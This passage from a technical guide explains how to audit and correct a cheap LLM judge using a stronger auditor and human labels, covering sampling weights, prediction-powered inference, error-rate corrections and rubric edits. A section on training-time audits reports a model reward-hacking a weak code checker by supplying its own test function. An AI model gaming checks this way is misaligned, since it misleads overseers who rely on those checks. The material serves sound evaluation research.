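Suppose the shop audits 200 of the 10,000 unsure replies and 100 of the 90,000 others. One in 50 unsure replies is audited, so each audited one stands for 50 replies. Each audited reply from the other group stands for 900. If the auditor disagrees on 80 of the unsure replies and 9 of the others, the estimated number of disagreements is 80 × 50 + 9 × 900 = 12,100, or 12.1% of the day's replies. Without the weights, the estimate would be 89 out of 300, or about 30%.

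The weights remove the bias but not the noise. One more disagreement among the sure replies would raise the estimate by 0.9 points. The table compares this design with the others, using the expected results of 300 audits:

| How the shop spends 300 audits | Disagreements found | Rate without weights | Margin with weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform random | 36 | 12% | 3.7 points |
| 150 passes, 150 fails | 53 | 18% | 4.0 points |
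| 200 unsure, 100 sure | 89 | 30% | 5.1 points |
| 300 unsure | 120 | 40% | no valid estimate |

The last design cannot give a valid estimate because the confident replies had no chance of being selected, and no weighting can correct for that. Ranking all the replies by uncertainty or novelty and auditing the top 300 has the same problem. The operator has to select replies at random, give every reply a nonzero chance of selection, and record those chances.

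An operator that meets these conditions can use a model to help choose items or make the estimate more precise without having to trust that model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that such an estimate remains unbiased even when the model that predicts the missing labels is wrong, so it recommends random human audits as the default. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats this arrangement as two-stage sampling, an older statistical design that collects a cheap measurement for every item and an expensive one for a subset. In both works, people provide the expensive labels. If an operator uses an auditor model's labels instead, the auditor's mistakes also enter the estimate.

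An operator can also adjust each item's chance of selection as results come in. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples uniformly until it has at least 30 human labels. It then learns which items' human labels are hardest to predict and audits those items more often, while keeping every item's chance at or above a fixed minimum. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 labels to produce an interval 10 points wide, while the best rival method needed about 1,100. The benefit depends on some items being much harder to predict than others.

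Their intervals also remain valid if the operator checks the results after every audit and stops once the estimate is precise enough. The ordinary margin of error assumes that the operator fixed the number of audits in advance, so it can be misleading if the operator uses the results to decide when to stop.

### The best sampling rate for a budget

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one to estimate the expensive rater's average verdict as precisely as possible. The expensive rater can be a person or a larger model, so the result applies directly to an audit.

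The estimate starts with the cheap judge's verdict on every item. For each audited item, it adds the difference between the two verdicts, divided by the sampling rate *p*. Let *c* be the price of a cheap verdict and *a* the price of an audit. *D* is the average squared difference between the two ratings, which for pass-or-fail verdicts is simply the disagreement rate. *V* is the variance of the auditor's verdicts, which is its pass rate times its fail rate. The best rate then follows in four steps:

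1. With *T* items, the expected squared error is (*V* − *D* + *D*/*p*) ÷ *T*. Auditing a smaller share makes *D*/*p* larger, so the estimate gets noisier.
2. Each item costs *c* + *pa* on average, so a budget *B* pays for *B* ÷ (*c* + *pa*) items.
3. Putting that number in place of *T* gives an error of (*c* + *pa*)(*V* − *D* + *D*/*p*) ÷ *B*.
4. When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on *p*. One is *cD*/*p*, which falls as *p* rises, and the other is *pa*(*V* − *D*), which rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal.

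Setting them equal gives the best sampling rate:

*p* = √((*c* ÷ *a*) × *D* ÷ (*V* − *D*))

The best rate falls as audits become more expensive and as the cheap judge agrees with the auditor more often. The shop's auditor fails 20% of replies, so *V* is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and *D* is 0.12. If an audit costs 20 times as much as a cheap verdict, the best rate is 39%. If the models disagreed on only 4% of replies, the best rate would be 13%.

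Once *D* exceeds *V* × *a* ÷ (*a* + *c*), or about 15% disagreement at the shop's prices, the operator gets a better estimate by spending the whole budget on the auditor's verdicts than by also using the cheap judge. At the shop's 12% disagreement, combining the two models would cost only about 4% less than using the auditor alone for the same precision. At 4% disagreement, it would cost about half as much as the auditor alone.

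However, the formula assumes that the operator pays for cheap verdicts only to make the estimate, and can judge as many items as it likes. A deployed judge has to read every reply anyway. The shop chooses only how many audits to add, so the 39% doesn't mean it should audit 39,000 replies a day. At its 1% sampling rate, the cheap verdicts still reduce the margin of error on the auditor's failure rate a little, from about 2.5 points to just over 2.

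Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived a rule for how often to audit each item. An item's chance of an audit should be proportional to the square root of its expected squared difference, up to a maximum of 1. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a reply four times as likely to cause a disagreement should be only twice as likely to be audited. The shop's unsure replies are 4.5 times as likely to cause one, so they should be audited at about twice the rate of the others, not 18 times as in the earlier example. About 57 of 300 audits would then go to unsure replies. The shop would find about 44 disagreements and get a margin of 3.5 points, both modest improvements on uniform sampling.

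In one experiment, researchers estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's on Chatbot Arena. The cheap rater was a small Gemma model, and the expensive one was the majority verdict from ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The targeted rule reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater would have needed alone. The researchers had set this rule using comparisons between other models. The gains were smaller when they had to label 200 items first to set it.

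Targeting often added little. On the full Chatbot Arena data, and on a test of whether a document supported the answers, the targeted rule did only slightly better than the best fixed rate. This was partly because the cheap raters' uncertainty estimates were inaccurate, since a version of the rule that used the true errors did much better. The fixed rate did better than the expensive rater alone in all the experiments, so it is a sensible place to start.

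High accuracy does not guarantee that a cheap rater will reduce the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues studied a method that uses human labels to measure a judge's two error rates, then corrects the judge's overall results. The method needed fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with a model it judged, even assuming that the judge's verdicts were free and unlimited. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 got about 80% of the questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

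### Choosing the comparisons most worth verifying

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for the labels that would most improve a judge's verdicts. The judge picks the better of two answers, and people, rather than a stronger model, verify its choices. A small neural network trained on the verified comparisons estimates how likely a person would be to agree with the judge on each of the others. The method also applies evidence from trusted comparisons to similar ones, and it reverses verdicts that it estimates are probably wrong.

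In each round, AURA gives every unverified comparison a score and sends the highest-scoring ones to people. The score is a weighted sum of four things:

- how close the estimated chance of agreement is to 50%;
- how much influence a label is likely to have on the network;
- how different the comparison is from those that people have already verified;
- how much supporting evidence has reached it from trusted comparisons.

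On 2,949 coding comparisons, AURA raised GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 63.9% to 67.2% using about 101 verified examples. Four standard methods, each using 590 examples, made the verdicts worse. The gain was much larger for a weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B, whose agreement rose from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 examples. However, that result varied by almost 10 points between runs.

The choice of examples accounted for little of AURA's gain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, AURA gained 3.3 points using its own selection method and 2.8 using random selection. When the researchers left part of the network untrained, random selection did better, gaining 2.6 points compared with 1.2. A selection method depends on estimating where the errors are, and early in an audit that estimate is likely to be poor. AURA always selects the highest-scoring comparisons, so its sample can't provide an unbiased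 error rate.

### Partial audits during training

Two studies tested whether a limited number of audits can stop a model from exploiting a weak checker. Both used the audits during training to update the weights of the model producing the answers, rather than to change a judge's prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about auditing a deployed judge.

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems. A weaker check rewarded any program that passed its tests, but the model could cheat by supplying its own test function. A stronger check, the real test suite, could examine only about a third of the programs that passed. The training method gives the model several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it reinforces cheating most strongly when few other attempts pass. The researchers therefore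 audited groups with few passing attempts first and heavily penalized any cheating they caught.

With targeted audits, cheating fell from about a quarter of attempts to almost none within ten training steps. When the researchers audited groups in random order, with the same penalty and the same share of passing programs, cheating rose to between 36% and 52%. The targeted audits also used about half as many strong checks. Even targeted audits failed to stop the cheating when they covered only a tenth of the passing programs.

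In a second environment, based on arithmetic puzzles, Li and colleagues also tried random audits with inverse-probability weights. These stopped the cheating too, but left the model 6 to 12 points less accurate on new problems than targeted audits did. The weights make a few caught cases count heavily, which makes each training step noisy. An operator using weights to estimate an error rate can reduce the noise by averaging over more audits, but here each noisy update changed the model.

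Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, got good results from random audits. They trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer and used the results to adjust the training, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of accepted answers gave 95.2%. The wrong answers could come from copying a misleading hint in the prompt, and a fault that common and uniform is easy to catch with a random sample.

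They also proved that the checker's own record cannot, in general, show which accepted answers are wrong, because a record in which every accepted answer is correct can look identical to one in which some are wrong. The same reasoning applies to a deployed judge. Its verdicts and confidence scores may help in choosing which judgments to re-check, but only outside information about the right verdicts can show whether those choices were good.

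### Keeping part of the sample random

Even an operator that targets most of its audits should choose some at random. If past audits found errors mainly in refund replies that the cheap judge was unsure about, an operator that relies only on targeting may keep checking those replies, find more errors there, and miss errors elsewhere. The problem gets worse after each correction, because a new prompt can change both the judge's errors and which replies it is unsure about.

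The simplest arrangement is to keep two separate samples. Of its 1,000 daily audits, the shop could choose 300 uniformly at random and aim the other 700 at doubtful verdicts, new topics and other likely trouble. It would look for faults in all 1,000 but estimate the disagreement rate from the random 300 alone, which requires no weights and gives a margin of error of 3.7 points. About 24 of the disagreements in the random sample would be on replies the cheap judge was sure about. If several of those had the same cause, the shop should start targeting that fault.

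## Reading the disagreements

In a typical random sample of 300 replies, the two models disagree on 36, and most of these disagreements are the cheap judge's errors. The cheap judge is also wrong on some of the 264 replies where the models agree.

### Errors the audit reveals and errors it hides

On average, the 300 replies divide like this:

| | Auditor right | Auditor wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
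| Cheap judge right | 249 | 6 | 255 |
| Cheap judge wrong | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 279 | 21 | 300 |

The audit shows the operator only that the two models disagreed on 36 cases (30 + 6) and agreed on 264 (249 + 15). It doesn't show which 15 of the agreements are shared errors.

Replacing the cheap judge's verdict with the auditor's on every reply would remove the 30 visible errors, keep the 15 shared ones and add the auditor's other 6, leaving 21 errors in 300, or 7%. If a person instead checked each disagreement and the operator corrected only the 30 where the cheap judge was wrong, the 15 shared errors would remain, or 5%.

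Let *c* be the cheap judge's error rate, *a* the auditor's error rate and *s* the share of replies on which both are wrong. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the chance that the cheap judge is the one at fault in a disagreement is

(*c* − *s*) ÷ (*c* + *a* − 2*s*)

For the shop, this is 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. The next table keeps the two error rates at 15% and 7% and changes only the overlap:

| Replies both get wrong | Disagreements in 300 | Cheap judge at fault | Its errors hidden by agreement |
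|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 66 | 68% | 0 of 45 |
| 1% | 60 | 70% | 3 of 45 |
| 3% | 48 | 75% | 9 of 45 |
| 5% | 36 | 83% | 15 of 45 |
| 7% | 24 | 100% | 21 of 45 |

If the two models' errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 1% of replies (0.15 × 0.07). As that share grows to 7%, agreement rises from 80% to 92%, although neither model has become more accurate. In the last row, the auditor is right in every disagreement, so it seems infallible, but it misses nearly half of the cheap judge's errors because it makes the same ones.

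The two models' errors can overlap much more on some items than on others. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated 96% of the most confident errors made by Jev, a cheap decision model, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. An audit of such a judge by a language model would miss most of its most confident errors.

To estimate the hidden errors, people have to check some of the agreements. Medical researchers call checking only the disagreements "discrepancy analysis", and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess medical tests, advises against it because it gives biased estimates. At the shop, it would put the cheap judge's error rate at 10% instead of 15%, and the auditor's at 2% instead of 7%. If people also checked a random third of the 264 agreements, they would find about 5 shared errors. Counting each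 of these three times would bring the estimate for the cheap judge back to 15%. Such a small count varies a lot between audits, so the shop should pool several days' results.

### Separating noise from a stable difference

A language model may give different verdicts when it judges the same item twice. Much of this variation depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

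Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the variation entirely. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare 50 pairs of answers ten times each at that setting. Its verdicts changed 6.4% of the time on average, but on 40 of the 50 pairs they never changed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found the same unevenness in two older small models at a temperature of 1. Over 50 runs per item, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. About a third of the items showed no variation, while verdicts on a few were split almost evenly. Yagubyan had chosen closely matched answers, so ordinary items should vary less.

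Two models can disagree on an unstable item even if they don't differ. If both pass a reply 70% of the time, they will disagree on it 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). An operator who wrote a rule to fix these disagreements would be correcting a difference that doesn't exist.

Running both models again on exactly the same input can show whether a disagreement is stable or noise. If the shop runs each model four more times, it has five verdicts from each. If the cheap judge passes a reply all five times and the auditor fails it all five times, the difference is probably stable and has a cause worth looking for. If either model's verdicts are split, at least part of the disagreement is noise. Five matching verdicts don't prove that a model is stable, since one that passes a reply 80% of the time will give five identical verdicts about a third of the time. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 runs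 for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time.

Re-running the auditor on all 36 disagreements would require 144 more audits, nearly half as many as the original sample. The shop can save money by re-running the cheap judge first, then re-running the auditor only where the cheap judge's verdict doesn't change.

It also helps to know how often the cheap judge's verdicts change when it judges the same replies again. If the shop reruns it on all 300 replies and 12 verdicts change, an auditor that was just another copy of the cheap judge would produce about 12 disagreements. This baseline differs widely between models. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five judges score news summaries repeatedly. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different scores about 2% of the time, while two runs of GPT-6 Luna, another small model, differed 25% of the time.

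### Finding the cause

After setting aside the unstable cases, a person can look for the causes of the remaining disagreements. The models' written reasons often help.

An ambiguous rubric leads careful judges to different verdicts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that left out a legal citation. Three examiners and three language models all noticed the omission, but the marking rules did not specify how many marks to deduct. One examiner marked strictly, two marked generously, and the models fell in between. The same split appeared on all three contested answers, though no judge had misread anything. Such disagreements have no correct verdict until whoever owns the rubric decides how to interpret it.

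Models cannot settle which reading of a rubric is right by agreeing with each other. Han and Kim had a strong model rewrite the parts of rubrics on which their five judges disagreed most, without showing it any human labels. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The disagreements showed where the wording was unclear, but not which reading the human experts had in mind.

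Judges may also differ over a clear rule. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) describes a physiology question whose rubric required answers to identify a hormone and mention a particular process. One answer named the hormone but left out the process, and the two judges penalised the omission to different degrees. Among the answers that the researchers' training method discarded over such disagreements, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating 99.6% of the time. When one judge is so consistently more lenient, the operator should look for a general difference in strictness before writing rules for particular cases. The shop's disagreements are more mixed, with the auditor stricter in about 22 of the 36 and more lenient in about 14.

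When information is missing, both models usually make the same mistake, so they disagree only when one of them happens to guess right. The missing information can be an unwritten convention. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev and all the language models gave lower ratings than people did on six of the seven sets of graded items, and the researchers suggest that the human raters were following unstated conventions.

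A lapse of reasoning occurs when a model fails to apply a rule it was given. Han and Kim found an example in Claude Haiku 4.5. One criterion required that a response not ask the user a follow-up question. The model correctly explained that a response asked such questions and should therefore fail, then marked the criterion as met. The criterion's negative wording apparently led it to report the opposite of its conclusion.

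That leaves the auditor's own errors. The auditor can't reliably identify these itself, so a person has to decide the case from the policy and the evidence. Suppose the shop's staff sort the 36 disagreements as follows:

| Cause | Number | Typical sign | What to change |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Rubric silent or ambiguous | 12 | Both models are stable but read the rule differently | Decide what the rule means, then add it to the rubric |
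| Missing information | 4 | The verdict changes when the model sees the missing record | The material both models receive |
| Lapse by the cheap judge | 8 | The rule is clear and the explanation misapplies it | Simpler wording or an example; if that fails, the model |
| Random variation | 6 | The cheap judge's verdict changes between runs | The temperature, the number of runs or a vague rule |
| Auditor error | 6 | A person upholds the cheap judge | The auditor's prompt, or nothing |

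A rubric change is the natural response only to the 12 cases in the first row. If it fixed all of them and caused no new errors, the cheap judge's error rate would fall from 15% to 11%. Clearer wording may also prevent some lapses, but its effect on random variation is unpredictable. When Han and Kim clarified their rubric for news summaries, scores from GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite became more stable between runs, while scores from Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 became less stable.

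### Correcting the total with prediction-powered inference

The same sample can correct the cheap judge's daily failure rate, which is 17% when 20% of replies deserve to fail. The adjustment is the one that Li's monitor makes, and its general name is prediction-powered inference:

corrected rate = cheap judge's rate on all replies + (reference rate in the sample − cheap judge's rate in the sample)

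Assume for now that people supply the reference labels. The cheap judge fails 17% of the day's replies. In one sample of 300, people fail 66 replies (22%) and the cheap judge fails 57 (19%), so the corrected rate for the day is 17% + (22% − 19%) = 20%. The labels alone would have given 22%, which is too high because the sample happened to contain more bad replies than usual. The cheap judge's higher failure rate on the sample than on the whole day shows this.

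The gain in precision is small if the judge is poor. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) gives the rule that, with enough unlabelled items, the method is more precise than the labels alone when the differences between prediction and label vary less than the labels do. For the shop, the variance is 0.149 for the differences and 0.160 for the labels, so the margin of error with 300 labels falls only from 4.5 points to 4.4.

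A refinement called PPI++ gives the cheap judge's verdicts a weight, *λ*, according to how useful they are:

corrected rate = reference rate in the sample + *λ* × (cheap judge's rate on all replies − its rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the cheap judge. When unlabelled items far outnumber labelled ones, the best weight is the covariance between verdicts and labels divided by the variance of the verdicts. That is about 0.54 for the shop, so the estimate becomes 22% + 0.54 × (17% − 19%), or 20.9%. This estimate is further from the truth than the original method's, but over many samples the margin of error is narrower, at 3.9 points.

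Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that no standard method can do better than a well-tuned PPI++ on pass-or-fail labels when the sample is large. They also tested PPI++ on human choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges' raw totals were sometimes so biased that their 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, against 35 to 44 for the plain method. But each test used only 40 to 50 human labels, and a standard calculation from those labels alone gives intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. With judges this weak, PPI++ corrected the judges' bias but gave no more precise an estimate than the human labels alone.

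### Correcting the total from the judge's error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, works backwards from the judge's error rates. It needs the judge's sensitivity, another name for its recall on bad replies (55%), and its specificity, the share of good replies that it passes (92.5%). The corrected failure rate is

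(judge's failure rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.17 + 0.925 − 1) ÷ (0.55 + 0.925 − 1) = 0.095 ÷ 0.475, or 20%. The numerator removes the good replies that the judge would fail by mistake, and the denominator scales up the result to allow for the bad replies the judge misses.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship in reverse to set a limit. If the shop wants at most 10% of replies to be bad, the cheap judge should fail at most 7.5% + (55% − 7.5%) × 10% = 12.25% of them.

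One clear advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it stays unbiased when the true failure rate changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with simulations. Suppose a faulty update to the chatbot makes 40% of replies bad, and the cheap judge now marks 26.5% as failures. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates gives 40%, whereas adding the old gap of 3 points gives only 29.5%. Prediction-powered inference would need a fresh sample.

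The correction also widens the margin of error. Dividing by 0.475 more than doubles any error in the numerator, and with 300 random labels the shop's margin would be 7.7 points, compared with 4.5 from the labels alone. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen estimate is always less precise than even plain prediction-powered inference, unless the judge is perfect. In their tests its intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which is close to useless. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to beat a direct estimate from the same human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set.

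Reusing old error rates can also make the better model look worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large. An operator that replaces its chatbot should therefore label some of the new chatbot's replies before applying error rates measured on the old one.

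When labels are scarce, it can be worth accepting a little bias to get a steadier estimate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within a range that is plausible given the labelled items. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence.

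All these methods correct the average without changing any individual verdict. After the correction, the shop's report shows a failure rate of 20% instead of 17%, but the cheap judge still misjudges 15,000 replies a day, and the reply promising a late refund is still marked as a pass. Changing individual verdicts requires a different kind of method. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), for example, uses human labels to adjust a judge's confidence on each item, which can reverse its choice.

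### When the auditor supplies the labels

When the labels come from the auditor, these formulas estimate the share of replies the auditor would fail. For the shop, that share happens to equal the true 20%, because the auditor wrongly passes 3,500 bad replies a day and wrongly fails 3,500 good ones. If all 7,000 errors were bad replies that it passed, it would fail only 13%. The correction would then move the cheap judge's figure from 17% to 13%, further from the truth, and a larger sample would make the wrong figure look more certain.

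Shared errors also make the result look more precise than it is. With 300 labels from the auditor, the margin of error for plain prediction-powered inference is 3.9 points, compared with 4.4 for human labels. The interval is narrower because the cheap judge agrees with the auditor more often than with people, and some of that agreement is on wrong answers.

The judge's measured error rates are wrong too. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that an imperfect reference tends to make a classifier look less accurate than it is if their errors are independent, and more accurate if their errors are strongly correlated. The shop's cheap judge is 85% accurate. It would score about 80% against an auditor with independent errors, but it scores 88% against its actual auditor, which also makes its sensitivity appear to be 62.5% instead of 55%. *A Meta-Analysis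 of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a worked example in which a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% when its errors correlate with those of the reference test.

Statistical methods can adjust for an imperfect reference, but they generally assume that its errors are independent of the errors of the model being checked. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested correction methods in simulations, and all of them did poorly when the errors were dependent. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labels instead of using human ones, but it allows the labels to share errors only if the cause is something the researcher has recorded, such as the topic. Two models that misread the same sentence in the same way would violate that condition.

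A few human labels can solve the problem without making the auditor redundant. Suppose the auditor judges 1,000 replies, and people and the auditor both judge a separate random sample of 100. The shop starts with the cheap judge's overall rate, adds the average gap between the cheap judge and the auditor from the 1,000, then adds the average gap between the auditor and the people from the 100. The result estimates the rate that people would have found, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points, compared with 7.8 from the 100 human labels alone.

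## Turning disagreements into a better prompt

The operator has to edit the cheap judge's prompt to change individual verdicts. Gaps in the rubric need different edits from mistakes in applying it, and any edit can also change verdicts that were already right.

### Kinds of correction

Adding a rule makes sense when the rubric has a gap, because the judge previously had nothing to apply. It also makes every later judgment slightly more expensive because, as *RubriX* (2026) points out, this kind of judge processes the whole rubric again for each item. A 100-word rule is about 130 tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for text. At 100,000 replies a day, that adds 13 million tokens, or about $10 a day at the price of GPT-5.4-mini, before any discount for repeated text.

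Long lists of rules are also harder to follow. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and two mid-sized Qwen models, to write text that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules at once. With 80 rules, no model obeyed them all in any response. That standard is harsh, because a model that follows each rule 95% of the time would obey all 80 less than 2% of the time, and only a few of a judge's rules matter for any one reply. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) reports a result that is more worrying for judges. In a text-replacement task, all seven models followed rules less reliably the further down the list the rules appeared. Operators tend to add new rules at the end, which may be the worst place for an important one.

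Rewriting the rubric is useful when rules overlap or conflict. It can shorten the prompt, but it also changes the instructions for replies that the judge already handles well. *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) shows how the parts of a rubric can interfere with each other. A small judge, Qwen3-8B, rated news summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. The researchers tuned an instruction for each quality separately, then put all four in one prompt. The judge's average correlation with expert ratings was 0.305 with the separate tuned prompts but 0.220 with the combined prompt. That was lower than the 0.284 it had reached with the original prompt, which did little more than ask for a rating from 1 to 5. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction was still about 4, and the researchers suspect that the longer instructions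 crowded out the shorter ones. A long new section on refunds could similarly make the shop's judge worse at spotting rudeness. Running a separate judge for each criterion avoids the problem but multiplies the cost.

Worked examples suit distinctions that are hard to put into a rule, such as the difference between a firm reply and a rude one, but they take up a lot of space and don't always help. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models with a bare prompt and with longer ones that added detailed instructions and examples. The longest prompts raised agreement with people from 0.910 to 0.941, where 1 is perfect, when the models rated how toxic a sentence was, but agreement stayed at about 0.96 when they rated how positive or negative it was.

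In the same study, the models checked 600 answers to difficult questions against the correct answers. Longer prompts barely changed their accuracy but made them stricter, lowering the share of errors that were false passes by 29 percentage points. The models averaged only about 21 errors, so the drop amounts to about six verdicts. The reference labels came largely from agreement among the models, which may make all of them look more accurate than they were.

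Changing the order or format of the output is a good way to address lapses. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a written critique can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Breaking a judgment into simpler questions may help too. In the lapse that Han and Kim found, the prompt could have asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether the response contained a follow-up question, and ordinary software could have turned a "yes" into a fail. The judge has to write more, though, and AI companies usually charge more for output than for input.

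Format changes can also have side effects. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges using a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity an average of 0.31 points too high, perhaps because a zero suggests "neutral". Eliav found no layout that was reliably best. Moving the rules between the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and the user's message helped two of five models, hurt two and made no difference to one, so an operator has to test such changes on its own judge.

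### General rules and memorised cases

A correction has to work on replies that nobody has seen yet. A rule like "Fail any reply that grants a refund on shoes bought six weeks ago" might correct the judgment of the late refund, but it would help with few other replies. A better rule would be: "Compare each promise in the reply with the shop's policy. Fail the reply if the policy does not allow the promise and none of its exceptions applies."

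Suppose the shop's policy makes an exception for faulty goods. If the judge applies each rule exactly as written, and finds nothing else wrong, the two edits give these verdicts:

| What the reply promises | Correct verdict | Memorised case | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on shoes bought six weeks ago | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Refund on a coat bought two months ago | Fail | Pass | Fail |
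| Discount that the shop does not offer | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Refund on faulty shoes bought six weeks ago | Pass | Fail | Pass |

To turn the case into a general rule, the editor has to work out why the reply passed under the old rubric. The rubric required only that a reply be polite and settle the request, so any generous promise would pass. The editor then has to think of good replies that the new rule might wrongly fail, and add exceptions for them.

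Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, automated this kind of reasoning for grading written answers. Their method groups errors by direction, because a model that sees several kinds of error at once tends to write vague rules that fix none of them. In one task, teachers assessed a student's mathematical reasoning, and a model graded their assessments from 0 to 2. Its most common error was to give 1 point to answers that deserved 0. A second step compared some of these errors with correctly graded answers and found that phrases such as "some understanding" had misled the grader. The method then proposed a rule that gave 0 to vague praise that cited no specific evidence from the student's work, and checked whether the rule was likely to cause other kinds of error.

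GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, did both the grading and the rewriting. Across three datasets, its average accuracy was 51% with the experts' rubrics, 70% after tuning by an earlier method that mixed the errors together, and 78% after tuning by the new method. Average kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.47 with the earlier method and 0.56 with the new one. In 93% of cases, the best final prompt came from rules aimed at a single kind of error rather than from combined rules. Accuracy can overstate the improvement. On one criterion it rose from 15% to 90% while kappa stayed near zero, apparently because the grader had just switched to giving the more common verdict.

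The shop's staff could do the same by working on the disagreements where the auditor was stricter separately from those where it was more lenient.

Automatic methods can also memorise cases. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one to write prompts for models answering Swiss law exam questions. One prompt included a rule that if a case pointed to defamation under a particular article of the criminal code, the answer should not turn to two other articles. Another included instructions to decide whether a question concerned Swiss law, a comparison between legal systems, or history and philosophy, and to structure the answer accordingly.

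Tuning with a strict judge's feedback produced the narrow instruction, and tuning with a lenient judge's feedback produced the general one. The researchers had each judge score answers written with the prompts tuned on the other's feedback. Prompts tuned on the lenient judge's feedback raised scores by 3.5 to 12.1 points, while those tuned on the strict judge's feedback raised them by 1.0 to 5.8. Only two judges were compared, so something other than strictness could explain the difference. The prompts were also instructions for answering questions, so the result may not hold for a judge's prompt.

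### How automatic prompt optimisers work

An operator with dozens of disagreements a day may want software to do the editing. An automatic prompt optimiser shows a language model the current prompt's failures, asks for a revised prompt, and keeps the revision if it scores better. PromptOps, the system built by Kleinkop and colleagues, does this for judges. A well-documented general method is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name. Applied to the shop's judge, it would work like this:

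1. The operator divides the labelled replies into a feedback set, which GEPA learns from, and a selection set, which it uses only to score prompts.
2. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool of candidates. At the start, the pool contains only the current prompt.
3. The cheap judge uses that prompt on three replies drawn at random from the feedback set. The software records whether each verdict was right, along with any available explanation of what went wrong.
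4. A language model reads the prompt, the judge's reasoning, the scores and the explanations, then writes a revised prompt.
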